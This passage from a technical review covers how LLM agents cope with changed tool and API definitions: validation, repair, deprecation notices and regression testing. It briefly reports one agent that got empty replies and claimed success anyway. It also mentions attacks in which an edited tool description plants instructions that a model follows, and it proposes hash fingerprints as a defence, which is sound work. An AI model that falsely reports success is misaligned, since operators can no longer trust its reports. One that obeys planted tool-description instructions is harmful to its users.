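      "allowed": ["account", "sum"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `$` stands for the whole set of arguments. The second problem appears only if the schema contains the line `"additionalProperties": false`, which forbids fields that the schema doesn't list. This line is worth adding because the validator then rejects the old call for its unknown field even if the provider makes `sum` optional. Without the line, the call would pass validation and fail silently.

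For change B, the required parameter `amount_cents` suggested earlier could look like this in the schema:

```json
"amount_cents": {
  "type": "integer",
  "minimum": 1,
  "description": "Amount in cents. 25000 pays 250 dollars."
}
```

With this change, the validator rejects the old call, which would otherwise fail silently. But as with the `Cents` type, the agent can clear the error by sending the same number, 250, under the new name. The error should therefore explain the conversion, for example with the hint "amount was in dollars; multiply it by 100". The provider has to write this hint, because an ordinary validator has only the new schema and can't produce it.

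### One repair after the definitions change

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, measured how well models correct rejected calls. They altered tool definitions in three main ways, none of which changed what the tools did:

- They added outdated examples, with old parameter names, to the descriptions.
- They renamed parameters.
- They added distractors, which are extra tools with similar descriptions.

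The tests used 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH and 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In the DICE-BENCH conversations, the details of a request are scattered among several people's remarks. Each conversation had one distractor, and each single request had three.

The software left valid calls unchanged. If a call was invalid, the model received the task, the current tool definition, its call and a list of the errors, and had one chance to correct the call. If the call didn't name a tool, the model first had to choose one from the list of tools. The table shows the percentage of correct calls by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

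| Method | DICE-BENCH | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed definitions, no second attempt | 71.7 | 58.0 |
| Plain retry | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Retry with a notice that the call was invalid and a list of tool names | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| Validation and one repair | 81.3 | 80.5 |

The two retry rows come from separate runs, in which the repair scored 81.3% and 79.5%. A plain retry sent the model the same prompt again with randomness set to zero, so it probably repeated most of its answers. The notice and the list of names helped only a little more, which suggests that the model needed a description of exactly what was wrong with its call.

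Some of the improvement is unrelated to the changed definitions. The repair corrected 29 calls in DICE-BENCH and 45 in the leaderboard tasks, but the model had already failed 10 and 12 of those tasks, respectively, with the original definitions. The repair leaves valid calls alone and, as expected, didn't break any call that had been correct. It increased token use by 33% in DICE-BENCH and 47% in the leaderboard tasks.

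The validator caught nearly all the failures that the changes caused. The model failed some tasks after the changes that it had completed correctly with the original definitions. In those tasks, the validator rejected 20 of 22 calls in DICE-BENCH and all 45 in the leaderboard tasks. The tools did the same thing before and after the changes, so these figures do not apply to changes in behaviour. After change B, the old call to `transfer` is still valid, so the validator accepts it and the repair never starts.

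Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested each change separately in DICE-BENCH. Outdated examples lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points and altered schemas by 0.7, or about four and two conversations out of 300. A single distractor lowered it by 4.7 points, almost as much as all the changes together (5.0). The two small drops support the earlier expectation that change A does little harm to an agent that reads the new definition.

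The simulated changes resemble real ones to some extent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 entries in Notion's and Stripe's published change logs and found close matches for nine. The other two were larger reorganisations. Eleven entries are too few to show how common each kind of change is.

The repair's benefit depended heavily on the model. On the leaderboard tasks, it raised the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama 4 Scout only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Llama often failed to name a tool even when asked again, so the software had no definition to check its call against. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points from the changes and regained 2.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A strong model will therefore probably gain less than Qwen3.5-9B did, though the check adds almost no overhead when calls are valid.

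### Prose, schemas and error messages in a small pilot

In those tests, the model always had a schema. Sigdel and Baral compared schemas with prose, using tools for finding software faults. One version described the tools in prose, the second used JSON Schema, and the third used the same schemas with structured errors. A program generated the prose and the schemas from the same source, so both contained the same rules.

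They counted calls that broke the schema's rules as interface misuse, and valid calls that didn't advance the task as semantic misuse. The table shows averages per run.

| Tool definition | Invalid calls | Valid but unproductive calls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Schema | 3.72 | 3.03 | 0% |
| Schema with structured errors | 3.72 | 3.03 | 0% |

Schemas reduced invalid calls by about a third, but semantic misuse more than tripled. Adding the two columns gives 6.3 bad calls per run with prose and 6.8 with schemas, so the schemas mostly changed the kind of mistake. A call that the validator rejects can't count as unproductive, so some of the increase in misuse may be calls that the validator would have rejected with prose.

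Sigdel and Baral's pilot can show very little about current agents. They tested one local model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 0.5B (about half a billion parameters), on eight tasks with three seeds (starting values for random choices). The model's settings were deterministic, so the seeds may have added little variety. The model never completed a task, so the results can't show whether schemas improve success. They also don't show that structured errors are useless, because a model this small may be unable to act on them, though the larger Qwen3.5-9B evidently could.

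### The same tools with different schemas

Providers can also reorganise a tool's schema without changing what the tool can do. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (September 2026), Liu, Tan and colleagues tested 11 models on up to 32 versions of the same 168 functions, which control things such as thermostats, locks and calendars. They verified that every version could carry out the same actions, then gave the models the same 2,748 tasks with each one. When a model made an invalid call, it received an error and could try again. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the model and the version.

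Renaming functions did little harm by itself for most models. When functions had meaningless names such as `fn_1748c5` but kept their descriptions, eight of the nine open models stayed within three points of their original scores. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 54% to 27%.

Merging several functions into one tool caused far more trouble. Suppose a provider combines `transfer`, `refund` and other functions into a single tool called `payments`. The arguments for a transfer could then take any of these forms:

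```json
{ "operation": "transfer",
  "transfer::account": "ACME", "transfer::amount": 250 }

{ "operation": "transfer",
  "arguments": { "account": "ACME", "amount": 250 } }

{ "transfer": { "account": "ACME", "amount": 250 } }
```

The first form is flat, the second puts the arguments in a shared object, and the third has a separate object for each function. The next table shows the success rate with separate tools and then the change in percentage points for each merged form.

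| Model | Separate tools | Flat | Shared object | Object per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |

No form of the merged tool was safe for every model. Gemma failed every task when the tool used the flat form, but did almost as well as before the merge when the tool had an object per function. A provider who merges tools can therefore break one customer's agent without affecting another's.

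Many of the rejected calls had the right function and the right values, but the model had called the old tool. In the payment example, it would call `transfer` directly instead of calling `payments` with `transfer` as the operation. Liu and colleagues measured this by running the tasks again and carrying out such calls as if they were valid. With the flat form, success rose by the following amounts:

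| Model | Gain when old-style calls work |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 38 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 points at most |

The newer Qwen3.5 models almost never made this mistake. Gemma also rarely made it, but failed by repeating itself until it ran out of turns.

These models had never used the separate tools, so they weren't remembering an earlier version of the API. The old names still appeared in the merged definition as allowed values of `operation`, and the models used them as tool names. An agent that has used the old tools may do worse. When Liu and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks, they found that a model copies old tool names from its conversation history, so they rewrote the history to show calls in the new form. After a provider reorganises its tools, an operator can do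 the same or start a new conversation.

An error message wasn't always enough to correct the habit. With the flat form, the software still rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls. A one-sentence explanation of the new form in the prompt raised the model's success from 36% to 64%, and forcing its first call to fit the schema raised it to 65%. Reinforcement learning on several versions of the schema raised success to 79%, but further training helped only with the kinds of change it included.

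One version closely resembles change C. To set a thermostat, the model had to open a transaction, send each value in a separate call and then commit, and nothing happened until the commit. Qwen3-4B's success fell from 77% to 28%, although it followed the procedure in 97% of tests with a single, simple instruction. A tester who tries `transfer` and `confirm` once in isolation may therefore overestimate how well the agent will handle them within a longer task.

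The stronger closed models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, also varied by 32 points between versions. They did worst on the versions that offered the functions of all 12 subject areas at once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' distractors had a similar effect, as did the added tools in the earlier tests of simulated server updates. An operator should therefore give at least as much attention to new tools as to renamed ones, and can limit the risk by showing the agent only the tools its task requires.

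### Which mistakes types remove

Types and schemas eliminate mistakes in the form of a call, for both programmers and agents. A correctly formed call can still mean the wrong thing, unless the provider makes the difference in meaning visible, as the name `amount_cents` does by including the unit.

| Mistake | Does validation catch it? | Another check that could |
|---|---|---|
| Old parameter name (change A) | Yes, if the new name is required or the schema forbids unlisted fields | – |
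| Tool name that doesn't exist | Yes | – |
| Wrong type, or a value that isn't allowed | Yes | – |
| Dollars sent as cents (change B) | Only the old call, and only if the provider renames the parameter | Compare the payment with the invoice |
| Missing `confirm` (change C) | No | Look for unconfirmed payments after the task |
| Someone else's account number | No | Look up the account holder's name |
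| Similar but unsuitable tool | Only if the arguments don't fit | Check the result of the task |

An operator can put some of the checks in the last column into ordinary code that runs before the tool:

```python
if call["amount_cents"] != invoice.total_cents:
    raise ValueError("Amount does not match the invoice")
```

This check would stop the repair that sends 250 cents for a 250-dollar invoice. But it compares the invoice with the number the agent sends rather than with the amount paid. If the provider later changes the unit again without renaming the parameter, the call will pass this check too, and only the account balance or the provider's payment record will show the mistake.

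## Documentation, version notices and deprecation warnings

A validator can reject a call in the old form, but the caller still has to learn what the new form means. After change B, only the provider knows that `amount` is now a number of cents. The provider can announce this in documentation, release notes, a tool description, a warning or an error message, each of which reaches different callers.

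### Why programmers miss or ignore notices

*A field study of API learning obstacles* (Robillard and DeLine, 2010) drew on surveys and interviews with more than 440 professional developers at Microsoft. Some of the most severe obstacles to learning a new API concerned its documentation and other learning resources. These developers knew they had something to learn, whereas a programmer whose code still works after an API changes has little reason to open the documentation.

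Deprecation warnings can reach such a programmer because the compiler or editor shows them during ordinary work. The old function still works while the warnings appear. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its developers deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

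Most projects that call a deprecated API don't change their code in response. Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger followed deprecations through a community of programs written in Smalltalk for *How Do Developers React to API Deprecation?* (2012) and found that many of the programs never changed. *To react or not to react* examined 297,254 projects on GitHub, with more than 1.3 billion method calls, and also found that callers mostly do nothing. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which developers eventually replaced only 22% of outdated calls.

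One likely reason is that ignoring a warning often has no consequences at first. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods through successive releases of 33 libraries. In 68.6% of cases, the old call still ran after the announcement. In the rest, the announcement apparently came too late to give callers time to prepare. Notices can also be hard to find, since only 38 of the 165 change logs in a preliminary sample had a section for deprecations. An agent that searches for that heading would miss most of the notices.

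A warning is more useful if it names the replacement. Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, cite two earlier studies that stress the importance of clear replacement messages. They checked the messages for 300 randomly chosen deprecated Android APIs and found that 231 named a replacement and 69 did not.

Callers of a hosted service can't keep the old version, but that doesn't always make them update in time. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits in which developers moved their programs off retired AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimated that 82% of these commits came after the shutdown date, when requests to the old model were already failing. The median commit was 39 days late.

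Of the late migrations that Kim's two coders confirmed, 40% repaired running software and 45% were planned changes whose commit messages mentioned no failure. The search misses projects that never migrated, and including them would make the results look worse.

The next table shows the share of late migrations for some of the retired services, before any correction for false matches.

| Retired service | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
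|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Developers generally migrated earlier when they had longer notice. In Kim's statistical model, a notice 2.7 times as long was associated with about three-quarters lower odds of a late migration. This result depends heavily on the Assistants API, though. Leaving that API meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, and the extra work may itself have made developers plan ahead. Six months' notice did almost nothing to speed up migration from the GPT-4 vision preview.

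Experience with earlier retirements didn't help either. In 85 projects that went through at least two, the late share was 73% both the first time and afterwards. Some developers learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. Kim points out that an e-mail notice goes to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor. Kim therefore recommends putting deprecation warnings in the service's responses and in the logs of its software development kits, where they reach the running program.

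### Deprecated calls in code completed by models

Models learn from the code that those programmers left unchanged. To measure the effect, Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of a deprecated Python function and its replacement from eight libraries. They found 9,022 functions on GitHub that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each function off just before that call and had seven models write the next line.

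Most of the completions used neither API in the pair. The table shows how often the model chose the deprecated one when it used one of the two.

| Model | After code written for the old call | After code written for the new call | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen 6B | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
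| StarCoder2 3B | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The last column covers only completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement. GPT-3.5 used one of the two in 13.2% of its completions, so deprecated calls appeared in about 5% of all completions. The figures in the last column also depend on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from old code. For a project full of old calls, the first column is the better guide.

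The surrounding code therefore seems to matter far more than the choice of model. But the two groups of prompts came from different functions and differed in more than age. The models may also have memorised some of these public functions, including the old calls. A cleaner test would take one function and update only the code around the gap.

The rate was usually below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn but 50% to 70% for PyTorch. When PyTorch's developers moved `lstsq` to `torch.linalg`, they didn't change how programmers use it, so the code before the call gives a model few clues about which name to write. Replacements that look almost the same are easy for programmers to adopt but may be the ones models most often get wrong.

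All seven models date from early 2024 or before, so the rates are no longer current. But newer models can still use outdated APIs. GPT-5.2, for example, imported a PDF reader from its former location in LangChain.

### Correcting the old call

Wang, Huang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting a model's call to a deprecated function. In the first, software replaces the old function's name with the new one, and the model writes the rest of the line. In the second, software adds a code comment naming the function to use, and the model writes the line again.

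Replacing the name produced the new call in 85% to 99.6% of cases. The comment's success rate ranged from 25.7% with the smallest CodeGen model to 97.2% with GPT-3.5, which follows written instructions better. Neither method guaranteed correct arguments. When the name was replaced, the completed line matched the original programmer's in only 31% to 48% of cases, though some of the other lines may also have been correct.

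The first method can fail because the model continues from a name it didn't generate. After the software inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, one model added `_meta_graph_def`, which made the correct name wrong. The method also requires control over the output as the model generates it, so it doesn't work with most closed models. For those, an operator has to use text in the prompt.

Mahmud, Che and Yang tested whether such text should also explain how to make the change. They studied 4,336 updates that developers had made to Android programs and derived a pattern for each of six kinds of change. The simplest applies when only the name differs. The program calls the new function on recent versions of Android and keeps the old one for earlier versions:

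```java
if (Build.VERSION.SDK_INT >= 23) {
    hour = picker.getHour();
} else {
    hour = picker.getCurrentHour();
}
```

A prompt that named the deprecated function and its replacement led to a correct update in 139 of 156 tasks. Adding the kind of change and its pattern raised this to 147. Each prompt was run only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The pattern didn't help when a field became a method or a method became a field (18 correct updates instead of 19), probably because developers had used that pattern in only 76% of such cases. A single example can lead to a wrong update when the right repair depends on the program.

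A third approach, model editing, adjusts some of a model's internal numbers to replace one piece of knowledge without retraining the whole model. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten editing methods on three small code models, using more than 70 deprecated functions. AdaLoRA was the best at getting the models to produce the new calls, but it also changed their answers to unrelated prompts. Lin and colleagues reduced this side effect by restricting the edits to layers that mattered mainly for the function in question.

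Model editing could suit a company that runs its own model and depends on a few changing libraries. It is less suitable for a tool like `transfer`, because the provider may change the tool again next month. An operator also can't edit a closed model.

### What documentation adds for an agent

The Android prompts supplied exactly the information the model needed. Real documentation is longer, and much of it describes things a model already knows. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) measured what documentation adds by giving nine models 224 office tasks in simulated copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agents wrote code that called these services, and they passed a task only if their code made the required changes and no others.

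Each agent attempted every task three times with no documentation, three times with the documentation for the service it needed, and three times with the documentation for all four services. The relevant documentation raised the pass rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with a gain of 14.0 points for Box but only 0.5 for Slack.

Box introduced a set of functions called Hubs in July 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. Pysklo and colleagues therefore compared the tasks that needed Hubs with the other Box tasks. This table shows how the relevant documentation affected a score that includes credit for partly completed tasks.

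| Model | 13 Hub tasks | 35 other Box tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +31.9 | −1.0 |
| Devstral | +31.3 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +15.5 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.4 | +7.4 |
| All nine models | +19.0 | +3.4 |

Documentation helped most on tasks for which training could not prepare the model. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather files in a hub. Without documentation, it tried an older Box feature called Collections, received empty replies and reported success anyway. With documentation, it created the hub and checked its contents.

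The Hub tasks had more room for improvement. Without documentation, agents scored 54.1 on them and 73.1 on the others. Hubs are also new functions with their own names, so the models had no old meaning to override. The result supports giving an agent documentation for anything newer than its training, but it doesn't show that the agent will then follow a redefinition such as change B.

Adding documentation can lower an agent's performance. When the prompt included the documentation for all four services, the average score for Linear tasks fell by 4.0 points, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by 14.9. An agent should therefore receive a change notice with the affected tool, not in a long bulletin covering all the provider's changes.

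### What a better tool description achieves

For a tool-calling agent, a tool's description is often the only documentation. Wang, Li and colleagues sorted the faults they found in MCP descriptions into 18 kinds. These faults included wrong parameter meanings, missing return values, 2,972 cases with no indication of when to use the tool, and 572 cases in which the described behaviour was missing from the code.

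They then tested how descriptions affect which tool a model chooses. They wrote good and poor descriptions for ten types of server, varying one quality at a time, and gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 requests. The percentages show how often it chose the tool.

| Quality of the description | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| States what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Matches the code | 15.9% | 7.1% |
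| Covers parameters, results and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Leaves out needless detail | 10.6% | 9.1% |

In a second test, GPT-4o-mini chose among five real servers that did the same job. When Wang, Li and colleagues improved one server's description, the model chose that server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

These tests measured which tool the model chose, not whether it used the tool correctly. A model can't see the code, so it can't check whether a description is accurate. The effect in the second row must come from wording that tends to accompany accuracy, such as more detail about parameters. The model might choose a tool just as often if its detailed description gave the wrong unit. After change B, a well-written description that still gives the amount in dollars could therefore do more harm than a vague one.

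### Where the old meaning survives

Even if the provider updates the description, the agent may still have the old meaning in its stored notes or in a saved procedure. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same change can affect two users differently. A statistics service starts to require `method="pearson"` in calls to its correlation function. One user's agent has nothing stored about the service, so it may fail once and recover. Another user's agent has a note with the old call and a saved procedure for weekly reports that depends on it, so the failure can spread to other reports.

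This is an argument with an invented example, not a measurement. Qian and colleagues reviewed 15 public benchmarks and found none that applied the same change to agents with different stored knowledge and followed its effects from one part of the agent to another. Liu and colleagues' tests of simulated server updates have the same gap, since their agents began with no experience of the old version.

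In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) divides agent memory into summaries kept in the context, searchable records of past events, databases, and saved procedures that the agent can run as code. Du warns that outdated memories can be worse than none. Summaries can also lose current information, because each round of shortening tends to drop rare details. A note that `transfer` now takes cents could disappear while the older, more frequent references to dollars remain.

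The following table lists the places where "dollars" can survive change B and what might correct it.

| Place | What can correct it | What doesn't reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | A current description or an error, at the moment of the call | Release notes that nobody puts into the prompt |
| Code around the new call | A compiler warning or a search for old calls | A new tool description |
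| Stored notes | A review when the definition changes, or an error that leads the agent to correct the note | A warning shown in another task |
| Saved procedures and finished programs | An error for the old call, or a warning in the reply that someone reads | A new tool description, because no model reads it |
| The current conversation | A new conversation, or corrected history | A new description that the client hasn't loaded yet |

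An error is the only notice that can reach all five, as long as the old call looks different from the new one. An operator can make stored notes easier to review by having the agent record the tool's name, the date and the definition's version with each note. When the definition changes, ordinary software can then find every note and saved procedure that depends on it.

### Testing whether agents act on a warning

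A deprecation warning is a weaker signal than an error because the call still succeeds, the tests pass, and the warning may be one line in a long output. In Kraishan's tests, agents treated a tool's result as a problem far more often when it contained an explicit error than when it was wrong without one. A deprecation warning falls somewhere between these two cases.

Coding agents already take part in migrations, since 43% of the commits that Kim matched named an AI assistant as co-author. The commits don't show whether a warning, a failure or a developer's request prompted the work. An experiment could separate these causes:

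1. Write a small library that no model has seen, with an old function and a replacement that both work.
2. Put it into projects whose existing code uses the old function, and give agents tasks that don't mention deprecation. Some tasks should require a new call, while others should involve an unrelated bug.
3. Vary only what the agent sees when the old function runs:

| Version | Output |
|---|---|
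| 1 | No warning |
| 2 | "This function is deprecated" |
| 3 | The same warning with the replacement's name |
| 4 | The same as version 3, with the date of removal |
| 5 | An error with the text of version 4 |

4. Record whether the agent uses the replacement correctly in new code, changes existing calls, tells the user about the warning or suppresses it.

Version 1 shows how often an agent finds the replacement unprompted, and version 5 shows whether it can make the change when it has to. If agents succeed with version 5 but not with version 3, they are ignoring the warning. If they fail with both, the message or the replacement is too hard to use. The experiment would need about 400 independent runs per version to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

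When an agent is fixing an unrelated bug, the best response to a deprecation warning may be to tell the user and leave the old calls alone, so the experiment shouldn't count every unchanged call as a failure. It should also confirm that the warning reached the agent. By default, Python shows a deprecation warning only when code in the main program triggers it, and many programs call libraries from other files.

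Until an operator has such results for a particular agent, it is safer to treat deprecation warnings as errors in the agent's test runs. Python and many compilers have a setting for this. The agent then has to deal with the old call before the tests can pass.

### Noticing that a definition has changed

MCP's change notifications alert subscribed clients to changed tool definitions. A client that relies instead on the tool list's lifetime can keep using the old description until the list expires. A payment made before then may be wrong unless the server rejects calls in the old form.

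The notification also doesn't show that the new text is trustworthy. Wang, Li and colleagues cite research on attacks in which someone edits a tool's description, which can contain instructions that the model then follows. A definition may therefore become harmful after an operator has approved it.

One protection is to store a fingerprint of every approved definition. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code that changes if even one character does:

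```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

if fingerprint(tool) != approved["transfer"]:
    raise RuntimeError("The definition of transfer has changed")
```

This check treats accidental and hostile changes alike, and it raises an alarm even for a corrected spelling mistake. New descriptions are among the most common changes to MCP servers, so an operator can expect frequent alarms. Showing the old and new text side by side makes each alarm quick to judge.

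The operator could instead pin the definition, so that the agent always sees the approved copy. This blocks a hostile edit but is dangerous after an honest one. After change B, the pinned copy would still read "dollars" while the server counted cents. When the definition changes for a tool that moves money or deletes data, the software should therefore stop calls to that tool until someone has reviewed the new definition.

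A fingerprint can't reveal change B if the provider leaves the definition unchanged. To detect the change, the operator would need to regularly send a small payment to a test account and compare the amount received with the amount sent.

### A notice for change B

A provider who makes change B openly can reach most callers with three messages. Suppose the required parameter `amount_cents` replaces `amount` on 1 March 2027, as suggested earlier.

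The first message goes out months earlier, in the reply to every successful call:

```json
{
  "status": "success",
  "paid": "250.00 dollars",
  "warning": "On 1 March 2027, amount_cents replaces amount.
              To pay 250 dollars, send amount_cents: 25000.
              Calls with amount will then fail."
}
```

The line breaks are only for readability. This warning reaches finished programs, but it helps only if someone reads their logs. Kim's results suggest giving long notice with a firm date. An agent that loads the definition before each task needs less notice, but the programs it has already written need as much as any other programs.

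On the day of the change, the provider publishes the new description:

> Pays an amount in cents to an account. For example, `amount_cents: 25000` pays 250 dollars. Before 1 March 2027, this tool took `amount` in dollars.

The last sentence is there so that agents whose notes still give the amount in dollars can tell which of the two sources is newer. The provider shouldn't include an example of the old call, since a model might copy it, although outdated examples did little harm in the tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

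The third message is the error for calls in the old form:

```json
{
  "error": "amount (dollars) is no longer accepted.
            Since 1 March 2027, send amount_cents (cents).
            To pay 250 dollars, send amount_cents: 25000.
            No money has moved."
}
```

The final sentence indicates that the agent can safely send a corrected call. The server shouldn't convert the rejected value and present the result as correct, because `amount: 25000` may represent 25,000 dollars, or 250 dollars that the caller converted to cents after reading about the change but sent under the old name.

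Programs can hide even this error from their users, as happened in 14 of the 180 confirmed migrations that Kim examined. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A payment program could similarly catch the error and mark the invoice as paid, so its operator should make sure before 1 March that a rejected transfer stops the program or alerts someone.

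## Repairing callers after a change and deciding whether to accept the repair

Even when the provider announces a change clearly, someone has to update the programs that still call `transfer` the old way. An agent can do much of this work, which consists of finding the call that now behaves differently and judging whether the new code is right. Many projects rely on their existing tests for both tasks, but those tests are often too weak for either.

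### Comparing the old and new versions

The most direct way to find a behavioural change is to run the same caller with the old and new versions of the API and compare the results. In *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots*, Monce, Degueule and colleagues (2025) describe Gilesi, a Java tool that makes the comparison at the API boundary, where calls pass between the caller and the library:

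1. Gilesi runs the caller's tests with the old version and records each call to the API, including the method, the arguments and the returned value or exception.
2. It runs the same tests with the new version and makes a second recording.
3. It compares the order of the calls and then their values, and reports any difference.

For example, a method in the Apache Commons Text library splits "apple,banana" into a list of two words. Up to version 1.9, the caller could add words to that list. Version 1.10 returned a fixed-length list, so adding a word raised an exception. A test that checks for "apple" and "banana" passes with both versions, but the recordings differ because they include the type of the list.

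Monce and colleagues planted 158 faults in two libraries, each time replacing the whole body of a method with a default result such as zero or `null`. They then ran the tests of 27 programs that use the libraries. The tests detected 89% of the faults, and Gilesi detected 96%, including all those the tests found. One program turns tables from web pages into spreadsheets. Its test checked only that the conversion finished, so it still passed when rows were missing.

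Monce and colleagues cite a study of 262 Java projects whose tests detected only 47% of the faults planted in libraries the projects used directly. These faults were unusually drastic, so this figure is probably too high for real changes.

Some of the faults that Gilesi missed changed what a method wrote elsewhere without changing what it returned. Change B has the same effect if `transfer` replies "success" before and after. The two recordings would then be identical, so the comparison also has to include the amount that reaches the supplier's account. A hosted tool's operator should make the first recording before the change, because the old version may not be available later. Recording the old version twice, as Monce and colleagues did, also helps to identify and exclude anything that varies without an upgrade, such as a date.

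If no test reaches the changed call, there is nothing to compare. In *BreakGuard*, Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) had language models write the missing tests for 89 upgrades that had broken real Java projects. They gave the models the calling code and the version numbers but no description of what had changed. A test counted as detecting a break if it passed with the old version and failed with the new one.

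The best setting, which used GPT-4o, detected 27 of the 89 breaks. Across all settings, nearly all of the 3,566 tests that detected a break did so because a class or method was missing, and only 25 compared a value. Most of the tests that missed a break never reached the changed part of the library. Others reached it with an unsuitable input. In one case, the tests called `getString()` only on text, while the change affected numbers.

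About two thirds of GPT-4o's tests in that setting didn't compile, and the models had no chance to correct them. A current agent that can run its tests should get many more of them to compile. It may still choose an unsuitable input, since a test that passes with both versions produces no error for it to correct.

### From a failing test to the call that changed

A failing test shows that something has broken, but often not which call is responsible. *Who Broke Me?* gives an example from a chat program that organises polls about coffee shops. It uses the JavaScript library lodash to pick three shops at random:

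```javascript
_.sample(shops, 3)       // lodash 3.10.1: a list of three shops
                         // lodash 4.17.21: one shop, the 3 has no effect
_.sampleSize(shops, 3)   // lodash 4.17.21: a list of three shops
```

After the upgrade, the old call still runs because JavaScript doesn't check the number of arguments. The program receives one shop instead of a list, stores an empty list of candidates and fails six tests. The error messages mention only the test file, not lodash.

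The explanation is somewhere in the differences between the two versions of the library's code, but these are usually far too long to read. In the 100 breaks that the researchers collected, the median length was 115,866 lines. Their repair method, BBCFixer, selects the relevant part before the agent starts work:

1. It runs the failing test with the old and new versions and records every call into the library, with its arguments and return value.
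2. It finds the calls whose return values differ and ranks them. Calls from the program's own code come before calls from other libraries, and among these, calls from files named in the error come first. If there is still a tie, the earliest call wins.
3. It searches the differences in the library's code for the top-ranked function and for names and values from the error message, and keeps the matching lines with a little context.
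4. It gives the agent the function's old and new return values together with those lines.

In the lodash case, the agent learned that `_.sample()` returned three items before the upgrade and one after. It named the cause within five steps and made the one-line fix by step 26. Without this evidence, the same agent kept editing `pickWinner`, the function that the failing tests pointed to, until it reached its 100-step limit.

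The 100 breaks form a benchmark called BBCBench, with 41 Python and 59 JavaScript projects. The researchers left out breaks where the error pointed straight to a line that needed one simple edit. An agent succeeded if the repaired project passed hidden tests updated for the new behaviour. The scoring program discarded any changes the agent made to the tests, and going back to the old library version counted as a failure.

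The researchers compared BBCFixer with a plain agent, given only the project and the error message, and with BDUpdater, in which the agent first searches change logs, release notes and commit messages. Each method attempted every repair three times with two inexpensive open models.

| Model | Measure | Plain agent | BDUpdater | BBCFixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-coder | Average pass rate | 49.7% | 38.0% | 58.0% |
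| | Breaks repaired in all three attempts | 33 | 15 | 42 |
| | Agent steps per successful repair | 125 | 220 | 92 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Average pass rate | 60.0% | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| | Breaks repaired in all three attempts | 42 | 47 | 56 |
| | Agent steps per successful repair | 99 | 118 | 84 |

BBCFixer passed 7 to 8 percentage points more often than the plain agent. The size of that gain is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 1 or 2 points to about 15. With qwen3-coder, searching the documentation did more harm than good, because the agent used up its steps before making a repair. Release notes therefore seem more useful when someone gives the agent the relevant entry than when the agent has to find it.

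The plain agents seldom investigated the upgrade. In 61% of the runs with qwen3-coder and 83% of those with GLM-4.5-Air, the agent consulted neither the library's documentation nor its code. In about two thirds of the failed runs, the agent never identified the function that had changed.

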